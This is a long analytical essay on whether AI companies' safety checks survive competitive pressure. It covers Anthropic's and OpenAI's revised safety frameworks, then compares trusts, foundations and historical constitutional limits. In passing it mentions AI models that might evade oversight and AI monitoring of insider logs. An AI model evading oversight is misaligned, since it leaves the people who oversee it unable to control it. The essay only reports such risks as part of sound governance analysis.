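These cases may have causes other than competition. A chief executive who dislikes supervision might do any of this even without rivals, and Taylor may only have been describing what the nonprofit's few employees do. The new directors also look less like a trend now that Paul Christiano has joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee.

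Outsiders can most easily detect changes to published policies, because they can compare the two versions. A committee's lack of staff is much harder for them to see. Policy changes are therefore the best-documented way that checks have weakened, though not necessarily the most important.

### Anthropic's revised promise

The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment applied whether or not other companies did the same.

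Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of them had been its own unconditional commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also set itself new safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

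Anthropic thinks that once AI can greatly speed up AI research, developers across the industry should make a strong argument that even insiders with full access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require controls that the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic plans to log its important development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders, but it does not promise to meet the full standard alone.

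Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

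Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the old promise was never much of a restraint when other developers had not made similar commitments, which is when people would most need it.

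The new policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
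| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The table includes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when safety is lowest in the race model. In that model, a leader takes more care as its lead grows, and Anthropic has written something similar into its policy. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

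The revision strengthened some other checks. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and give its regular-clearance staff the unredacted version. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create the danger anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This adds to the trustees' power, since they normally cannot veto anything management does. But the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy, and it adopted this revision about two months before the trust's directors became a majority of the board.

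### OpenAI's changes

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

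There is a sensible case for letting OpenAI lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous instructions, blocking the same instructions in ChatGPT protects few people and hinders legitimate researchers. But OpenAI would have to judge the competitor's safeguards from outside, and it could lower its own until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. It does not seem to have announced any such adjustment.

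OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. The comparison below draws partly on Not For Private Gain's reading of the two.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Includes models used only inside OpenAI | Models released externally, "and in some cases internally" if they might evade oversight |
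| Outside experts | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models at the most dangerous level | Further development stops until safeguards are in place | No such rule, though OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk |

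OpenAI kept the old framework alongside the new one. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including where its practices go further than the law requires. A company that faces penalties for breaking its legal framework has an obvious reason to promise no more in it than the law requires.

OpenAI's stronger promises are still in the Preparedness Framework, where breaking them has milder consequences than in the legal framework. Under pressure from a rival, OpenAI could depart from the Preparedness Framework and face mostly bad publicity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee also has a limited role in changing the legal framework. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process, and the company presents important changes to the committee "for oversight", with no stated requirement that the committee approve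 them.

### When companies have slowed down

Companies sometimes hold back despite competitive pressure. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested two delays. The case with the fullest public record is OpenAI's Astra model, whose test results helped lead the company to pause some work in August.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra reaching its Critical threshold. On August 18 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On September 3 it released Astra, by then rated Critical, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

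OpenAI told its competitors and the public about a danger it could have kept quiet, and spent money on safeguards. But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, so the Astra case shows only that a company in a race can delay briefly. It is weak evidence about whether one could hold back a model for a year. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and had commercial reasons to avoid another.

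OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because it gave a competitor a chance to get ahead. In his later review of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can tell whether GPT-6.1 would have kept OpenAI ahead, but OpenAI's managers accepted some risk of falling behind.

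### Would stopping alone help?

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. To use invented numbers, suppose a careful company has a one-in-five chance of being first to build a very powerful AI, and the risk of disaster is 10% if it is first and 40% if a rival is. The overall risk is 34%. If the careful company stops and its rivals carry on as before, the risk rises to 40%.

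The argument depends on the rivals carrying on as before. Stopping would help if having one fewer competitor made them careful enough to bring their risk below 34%. In the race model, teams do take more care when a competitor leaves. With *µ* and *e* at 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, the risk falls from 50% to zero when one of two teams leaves, because the other no longer has any reason to hurry, but only from 80% to 75% when one of five leaves. The model also assumes that all the teams are alike, so it leaves out the difference in care on which Anthropic's argument relies. The case for stopping alone is therefore strongest when a company has few rivals, and weakest when it has many and they are much more reckless.

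A company is also a poor judge of whether it is more careful than its competitors. If five companies each believe they are, none will stop, and at least some will be wrong. Hart and Zingales raise the moral question of whether it is acceptable to do harm because others would do it anyway, but they do not settle it.

In its Charter, a statement of principles that it must keep under its agreement with California, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. That would reduce the number of teams competing without giving the lead to a careless one. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards the promise. To act on it, OpenAI would have to admit that a rival was ahead and could be trusted.

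According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would slow down as part of a wider agreement, but not by itself. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to develop better AI faster. Its managers may sincerely believe that continuing to compete is good for humanity, but they would also have a strong commercial reason to say so.

It is hard for a board to resist the argument that a worse company will win if theirs holds back. Directors who would refuse to risk a catastrophe for profit might accept the same risk for this reason. Anthropic's policy at least requires some evidence. If the company thinks the industry's risk is high and relies on this argument to go ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. The directors and trustees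 could then question the comparison, though they would know much less about competitors' safeguards than about their own company's.

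## Have trusts and foundations restrained managers in other industries?

Some trusts and foundations have restrained managers when they held enough votes to replace the directors. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board of the Danish drugmaker it controls, though it wanted to revive the business rather than protect the public. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a board with a social mission but no shares fought the parent company for more than four years and lost all its independent directors.

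### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through special shares after selling stock to the public. In 2000 they sold the company to Unilever, a consumer goods group, which agreed to an unusual board to win the deal. Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares this board with the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic.

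The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever owned all the shares and kept the remaining powers, including control of the finances. It also chose the chief executive, so everyone who might carry out the board's wishes worked for someone Unilever had picked.

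The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says it saved a Vermont factory that the chief executive wanted to close in 2008.

In July 2021, the Ben & Jerry's board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. A year later, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued, and settled in December 2022 in return for charitable payments and a promise to respect its authority. It sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked its statements about Gaza.

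The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) alleges that a Unilever executive told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in 2024 to "fix your board" or lose his job. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says the chief executive later resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum immediately gave the Ben & Jerry's directors a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January only two of eight directors were left, both linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Unilever's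 chief counsel had once said of the arrangement, "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock," but Magnum's term limit had roughly that effect.

The directors argue that disqualifying them was a way of removing them without their colleagues' consent. Magnum and Unilever say they amended the bylaws lawfully. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel, in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports that the judge held that the sale agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over the missed payments.

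The ruling exposed a flaw in the design. Unilever had made its promises to a company it was about to own, and an owner is unlikely to let its subsidiary sue it. The directors had warned the court that this reading would leave Unilever to police itself. Cohen, who gave up control in 2000, is now running a public campaign called "Free Ben & Jerry's", according to Fortune's *They ain’t got no soul* (2026).

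### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Unlike the Ben & Jerry's board, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has voting control of its company, Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation's investment company owns just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk, but that stake includes all the shares that carry ten votes each. The foundation controls 77% of the votes, and its rules require it to keep control, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*.

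By the autumn of 2025, Novo Nordisk had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price had slumped, and its board had replaced the chief executive. The board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. That October, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it wanted more extensive change and did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March.

The chair, Helge Lund, told shareholders that the two sides could not agree on governance principles or board membership. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that he and six other directors stepped down at a special meeting on November 14. Shareholders elected four replacements, led by Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chairs the foundation. Less than four weeks passed between the public announcement of the dispute and the election of the new board.

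The new directors won more than 90% of the vote, according to Virginia Business, but this is weak evidence that other investors approved. The foundation held 77% of the votes, so even if every shareholder voted, about 43% of the other votes could have gone against them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, and did so again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, because of concerns about shareholder protection, Chopping (2026) reports in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*.

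Nobody at the company could have stopped the foundation, and some investors thought the old board deserved to be replaced. One portfolio manager told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that Novo Nordisk had launched Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity and lost its early lead. He considered the new governance a problem but thought shareholders might accept it for a while.

Sørensen has promised to stay for no more than two or three years, after which the foundation would return to arm's length. Until then he leads both the company's board and the foundation that is supposed to judge it. Five of the eight directors elected by shareholders now count as independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, and employees elect additional directors.

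### The Hershey Trust

In 2002 the trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, but the state of Pennsylvania stopped it. The trust, which supports the school Milton Hershey founded for needy children, held about 31% of the company's stock and 77% of the votes. Nearly all the trust's money was in Hershey, so the trustees had a good reason to sell and diversify. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion.

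Residents and workers in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale and won a temporary order. The trustees then voted ten to seven to reject Wrigley's offer. The state soon passed a law that made it harder for the trust to give up control without the attorney general's knowledge.

In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. They put the loss to shareholders at about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. By this measure, the attorney general hurt the children he was supposed to protect, though share prices leave out the harm a factory closure would have done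 to the town, which he said he was preventing.

The trust could have dismissed every director of the company, but it still lost to an official who held no shares. His authority came from charity law, which also gives California and Delaware authority over OpenAI.

### A foundation that acted too late

Germany's Krupp Foundation was the largest shareholder in the steelmaker ThyssenKrupp, with about a quarter of the stock. It could send three members to the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses a German company's managers. The foundation's founder had wanted it to preserve the company's unity.

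In the mid-2000s ThyssenKrupp decided to build steel mills in Brazil and Alabama. The mills eventually cost about €12 billion, and the company lost about €5 billion in the year to September 2012. Gerhard Cromme had chaired the supervisory board since before the project began. He also sat on the board of the foundation, whose elderly chair, Berthold Beitz, had long regarded him as a likely successor. Cromme gave up both positions only in March 2013. Later that year ThyssenKrupp had to sell new shares to raise money, and the foundation's stake fell below the 25% it needed to block major changes.

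With a quarter of the stock, the foundation could not have dismissed the managers by itself, but its early opposition would have been hard to ignore. Part of the problem was probably that the man it most needed to question was one of its own trustees. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

### What the Danish statistics show

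Four cases are too few to show how foundations usually behave. Denmark offers a larger sample because foundations control many of its companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors have studied them for decades.

In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on profitability and share returns, which is surprising because nobody at a foundation gets richer when its company does well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with those under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

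The low turnover of managers could mean that foundations are patient or that they put up with poor managers for too long, and the turnover figures alone are not enough to tell which. One might expect strict supervisors to dismiss more people, unless they also chose better managers in the first place.

Selection bias also affects the survival figures, because founders tend to hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 strong companies, each with a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, and 900 weak ones, each with a 10% chance. If foundations take over 50 of the strong companies and change nothing, those companies will still have a 60% survival rate, compared with about 13% for all the others. Researchers can adjust for size, age and industry, but they cannot easily measure the quality that made a founder think a company was worth preserving.

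Comparing foundations with each other avoids some of this problem. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, in work later published as *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). Companies did better when they were more distant from their foundations, for instance because different people ran the two. Successful companies may find it easier to keep that distance, but the result gives some support to critics of shared boards.

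All of these studies measure commercial success. They do not show how often a foundation made its company give up profit for the sake of outsiders, which is what an AI company's foundation is supposed to do.

### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter think Hershey and Novo Nordisk are poor guides to AI companies because the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation want much the same thing as other investors. The trust needs Hershey's profits to run its school, and the foundation needs Novo Nordisk's profits for medical research and other good causes. But OpenAI's mission may require it to abandon a profitable model.

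Fried and Reiter found only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that took money from investors and then let people who choose their own successors override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. Patagonia and Bosch also have mission bodies, but no outside investors.

Critics usually worry that such guardians will give way to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted. The Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in the settlements, but the result was a licensee who could sell there forever. OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman, but he returned, and most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left.

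The paper discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Its account of Ben & Jerry's is still fairly persuasive on the outcome, but less persuasive on the cost to Unilever. The paper reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing results that July, so neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott.

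The case against OpenAI's old board is weaker. Nobody knows how safe the company would be today if the directors had left Altman alone. Fried and Reiter count Mira Murati among the safety-minded people OpenAI lost, but she had wanted Altman to stay. The failures at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's also had different causes. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not withstand the reaction, whereas the Ben & Jerry's directors never had the power to dismiss theirs. Giving the Ben & Jerry's directors less power would not obviously have helped their mission.

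Fried and Reiter's most useful argument is that a structure has to work with people its designers will never meet. The first Ben & Jerry's directors had served quietly before the sale, and nobody in 2000 expected their successors to fight Unilever over the West Bank. That is a reason to let somebody remove bad guardians, and they praise Anthropic for allowing a large enough majority of stockholders to abolish its trust. Fried told Gioino that the trust's guardians would probably back off if investors strongly disliked their plans.

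Fried and Reiter admit that this "kill switch" makes the trust less able to protect the public. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is really in danger. But investors and trustees may disagree about whether a danger is real, and investors have a strong financial reason to doubt it. The paper predates Anthropic's listing, which gave the founders so many votes that outside shareholders could not abolish the trust if the founders all opposed it.

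### Which powers mattered

The table compares the bodies at the time of each conflict with the two at AI companies.

| Body | Directors of the company it can choose | Its shares | Who outside the body can enforce its duties or rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Their own successors, on a board that could not choose the chief executive | None | No public authority, and the directors cannot sue for the company |
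| Novo Nordisk Foundation | All those elected by shareholders, through its votes | Over 25%, with 77% of votes | Danish authorities supervise foundations |
| Hershey Trust (2002) | All | About 31%, with 77% of votes | Pennsylvania's attorney general |
| Krupp Foundation | Three members of the supervisory board | About 25% | German authorities supervise foundations |
| OpenAI Foundation | All | 26% after the 2025 restructuring | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
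| Anthropic's trust | Four of seven | Special shares with no claim on profits | The company and some large stockholders |

The power to choose directors mattered most, but only where those directors could dismiss the managers. Owning shares also protected the Novo Nordisk Foundation from having a parent company rewrite the rules against it, as happened to the Ben & Jerry's board. Anthropic's trust has no parent company either, but the founders and employees can apparently overrule it if they act together.

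A right to sue helped the Ben & Jerry's directors win a settlement in 2022 but did not keep them in their seats. Lawsuits are slow, and an owner can change the board before the case ends. A public authority can move faster and does not need the company's permission to sue, but it may have its own reasons for acting, as Fisher's campaign for governor suggests. It can also reverse its position. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a share listing.

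Even a foundation with all these powers may use them to make a company more competitive. Novo Nordisk's directors lost their seats after the company fell behind Eli Lilly. If OpenAI fell behind Anthropic, its foundation could replace cautious directors with people who promised to catch up. The attorneys general expect the foundation to choose directors who will further the mission, but the foundation could argue that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead.

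## Which limits on rulers outlasted the emergencies that produced them?

The limits that lasted were mostly those that some powerful group had a continuing reason to enforce. After England's revolution of 1688, Parliament kept its power over the king because he had to keep asking it for money. Magna Carta gave 25 barons sweeping formal powers to enforce it in 1215, but the arrangement collapsed within months.

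Unlike a kingdom, a company is subject to courts, but courts are slow. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman in five days, and in a fight that short a board depends on its allies almost as much as the barons did.

### Why some limits enforce themselves

A ruler can often defy one group of subjects but not all of them at once. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 2014, first published in 1997) therefore treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A limit holds when those who could punish a breach agree on what counts as one and expect each other to act. Such a limit is self-enforcing because nobody above the ruler has to step in.

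A small game with invented numbers shows how this works. A ruler governs merchants and landowners. If he respects both groups, he gets 2 and each of them gets 10. But he can seize 4 from the merchants. Each group then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to give up 1 to resist. The ruler falls, and the merchants recover their property, only if both groups resist.

| After the ruler robs the merchants | Ruler | Merchants | Landowners |
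|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the merchants resist | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the landowners resist | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither resists | 6 | 6 | 10 |

If this happens only once, the landowners do better by not resisting, whatever the merchants do. The merchants know this, so they don't resist either, and the ruler keeps the property.

The landowners have more reason to help if they might be next. Let *q* be the probability that a ruler who gets away with robbing the merchants will later take 4 from the landowners, and *p* the probability that the merchants resist now. Resistance costs the landowners 1 and saves them 4 with probability *pq*, so it is worthwhile when 4*pq* is more than 1. If *q* is 50%, the landowners should resist only if they think the merchants are more than 50% likely to resist. The merchants, who have already lost 4, should resist if they think the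 landowners are more than 25% likely to join them.

The same two groups can therefore either resist together or not resist at all, depending on what each expects the other to do. A written rule can change those expectations, even though it changes none of the payoffs in the table. Robbing the merchants brings the ruler 6 if he survives, and behaving brings him 2, so he should hold back only if he thinks joint resistance is more than two-thirds likely.

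A clever ruler will try to divide his subjects. If he gives the landowners half of what he took, he still ends up with 4. By resisting, the landowners would now lose that 2 and another 1 in the fight, but they would only avoid a 50% chance of losing 4 later, which is worth 2 to them. So they will stay out even if they are certain that the merchants will fight. Stock that gains value with every launch may have a similar effect on the employees whose support a cautious board would need.

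Subjects also have to notice the breach. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models a large population in which anyone can protest at some personal sacrifice, but the ruler falls only if enough people do. When citizens see only how the ruler has treated them personally, and small protests go unnoticed, nobody in the model protests and the ruler takes everything. Regular elections help because everyone learns at the same time if the ruler cancels one. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) similarly argues that people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. OpenAI's duty to publish a yearly report on its mission is weak in this respect because it sets no date for the first report, so there is no particular day on which everyone can agree that the company has broken it.

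The argument also implies that these limits mainly protect people who can punish a breach, a group that does not include strangers whom an AI model might harm.

### Five limits and their first tests

Looking only at famous limits that survived makes limits on rulers seem more durable than they are. Most national constitutions last less than two decades, according to *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015). The five limits below all lasted in some form, though not always the form their designers wanted.

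| Limit | Emergency behind it | Enforcer | First serious test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magna Carta, 1215 | A revolt against King John | First 25 barons, later the barons and bishops at large | The 1215 version fails within months, but Henry III gives way under the reissued charter in 1234 |
| English settlement, 1689 | The overthrow of James II | Parliament | William III accepts deep cuts to his army in 1697–99 |
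| West German rule on removing a chancellor, 1949 | The fall of the Weimar Republic and the Nazi dictatorship | Parliament | An attempt to replace Willy Brandt fails by two votes in 1972 |
| India's 44th Amendment, 1978 | Indira Gandhi's Emergency | Cabinet, Parliament and courts | The government amends the constitution again in 1988 to get around it in Punjab |
| Venice's Council of Ten, 1310 | An armed plot against the government | The council itself, which the nobles elected | The council executes the head of state in 1355 |

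### Magna Carta outlives its committee

King John had lost Normandy and taxed his barons heavily to win it back, but his campaign failed in 1214. Rebel barons took London in May 1215, and in June he agreed to Magna Carta at Runnymede. Among other things, it forbade him to imprison free men or take their land without a lawful judgment.

Clause 61 let the barons choose 25 of their own number to enforce the charter. If the king broke it and did not put things right within 40 days of a complaint, the 25 could seize his castles and lands with the help of anyone who wanted to join them, but they could not harm him or his family.

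This came close to a legal right to wage civil war. The committee consisted of John's opponents, so his supporters had little reason to accept its judgment of what counted as a breach. The barons also kept London after they should have returned it. John appealed to Pope Innocent III, who annulled the charter in August, and by autumn the two sides were at war.

Jacobi and colleagues argue that a lasting constitution must both help citizens coordinate and lower the stakes of politics. Clause 61 helped the barons coordinate, but it raised the stakes. John could now lose his castles whenever 13 of his enemies decided that he had broken his word, so he had a strong reason to fight while he still held them.

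King John died in October 1216, leaving a nine-year-old heir, Henry III, and a French prince in control of much of the southeast. The boy's regent, William Marshal, reissued Magna Carta to win back the rebels, but left out the committee of barons that was meant to enforce it. In 1225 Henry issued what became the definitive version, in return for a tax. Later kings confirmed it many times, often when they needed money.

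The reissued charter was seriously tested in 1233, when Henry took a manor from a baron named Gilbert Basset without a judgment. Basset and his allies rebelled, and the bishops threatened the king with excommunication. In 1234 Henry dismissed the ministers behind his policy and accepted that the seizure had been unlawful. Barons and bishops had enforced the charter without a standing committee. It gave them a shared standard, and they had their own reasons to defend it. Such enforcement was patchy, and kings kept breaking the charter when they thought they could.

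### How Parliament kept its hold after 1689

The Stuart kings of the 17th century got around their promises in several ways. They dismissed judges who ruled against them and borrowed money under threat. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for a year at 10%, paid the interest, and then refused to return the principal. His lenders waited until 1628 for it (North and Weingast, *Constitutions and Commitment*, 1989).

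The fall of his grandson James II closely resembles the two-group game. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to stop them from electing its opponents, the Whigs. Only one of the 104 members whom the rechartered towns sent to Parliament was a Whig. The king's supporters, the Tories, put up with this. But James then turned on them too, and they joined the Whigs to remove him in 1688. William of Orange invaded from the Netherlands, James fled, and Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary.

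The settlement that followed required Parliament's consent for taxes and for a peacetime army. The army rule could not physically stop a king from raising troops. But Cox (2012) points out in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that a king who planned to crush Parliament would now have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organize.

Cox thinks Parliament's most important new weapon was the time limit on taxes. James had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then for one year, four years and five. Cox measures the strength of this leash as the present value of the income that Parliament could cut off, divided by the monarch's total yearly income:

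*T*(1 + *r*)^−*n* / (*P* + *T*)

Here *T* is the yearly income that Parliament could end in *n* years, *P* is the permanent income and *r* is the discount rate. William and Mary received about £2.90 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.69 million as permanent. If Parliament could end the other £2.21 million in a year's time, then at a discount rate of 10% the threat was worth about £2.01 million, or 69% of their income, compared with 7% for James.

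North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement enforced itself. Parliament had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, so William had to take the threat of removal seriously. He also gained from the bargain, because Parliament voted him enough money for a major war against France.

Cox puts less weight on removing the king, which was dangerous for everyone. Parliament could instead threaten to withhold money, and it gradually learned to use that threat to force out ministers while leaving the king in place. The milder threat was more believable because carrying it out was less dangerous.

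Parliament continued to limit William's power after the war ended in 1697. He wanted to keep a large army in case France attacked again, but Parliament cut the force in England to about 7,000 men by 1699 and made him send his Dutch guards home. He drafted an abdication speech but gave way. Parliament also kept control of borrowing. Cox estimates that the loans it authorized in 1699–1700 came to 46% of royal income a year, compared with about 5% under James.

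No safety body at an AI company is known to control funding in this way. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee can object to what management does, but neither company has to ask them for its funding every year.

The rules may also deserve less credit than the people who enforced them. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) argues that the revolution came from structural change rather than institutional design. Agrarian capitalism had produced an elite that did not depend on royal favor for its income and therefore wanted a system that guaranteed its legal rights. If this is right, copying Parliament's powers would achieve little where everyone depends on the ruler for income. Most people with inside knowledge of an AI company earn their living from it, so they are more like courtiers than independent landowners.

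### Did lenders believe the Crown?

North and Weingast looked for evidence in the market for government debt, since people who lend to a king rely on him to keep his word. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2–3% of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40%. It paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. When the government set up the Bank of England in 1694 to lend it money, investors subscribed a third of the total on the first day. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

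The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates and were no lower than those of some countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

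Cox replies that the revolution should have changed the amount of lending more than the interest rate. Lenders who distrust a king can charge him more, but a higher rate also gives him more reason to default, so they are safer lending him less or for a shorter time. Long-term lending did grow abruptly. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, when William conceded that he could not issue it without Parliament. It had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. When Cox separates short-term loans from long-term ones, he also sees a prompt fall in interest rates. Short-term rates fell from 10% in the early 1690s to between 7% and 9% in 1694–1700, and long-term rates from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% by 1699.

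The amount of lending is the better evidence, although war affected that too by increasing the government's demand for money. Earlier kings had also been desperate for money, but nobody would voluntarily lend to them for long periods. Tax receipts roughly tripled between the Restoration period and 1700, so lenders may have trusted the taxes more than the constitution. But Cox thinks Parliament was willing to vote for those taxes because it could now control how the king spent them.

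The effect on the wider economy is more doubtful. In *Financial Developments in London*, Sussman notes Gregory Clark's 1996 finding that the revolution did not significantly affect the real return on capital.

The English case suggests that a check meant to make promises believable can work and still take a long time to produce its full benefit. Britain could not borrow as cheaply as the best continental borrowers until about 1730. A company with rivals a few months behind it may not be willing to wait that long.

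### No removal without a successor

In Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933), it was easy to bring down a chancellor but hard to replace one. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together won more than half the seats in parliament. That September, parliament voted 512 to 42 against Chancellor Franz von Papen, but his opponents could not have agreed on a government of their own. Chancellors without a majority had come to rely on the president's emergency powers.

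Under Article 67 of West Germany's 1949 constitution (the Basic Law), the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. The president must then appoint the winner.

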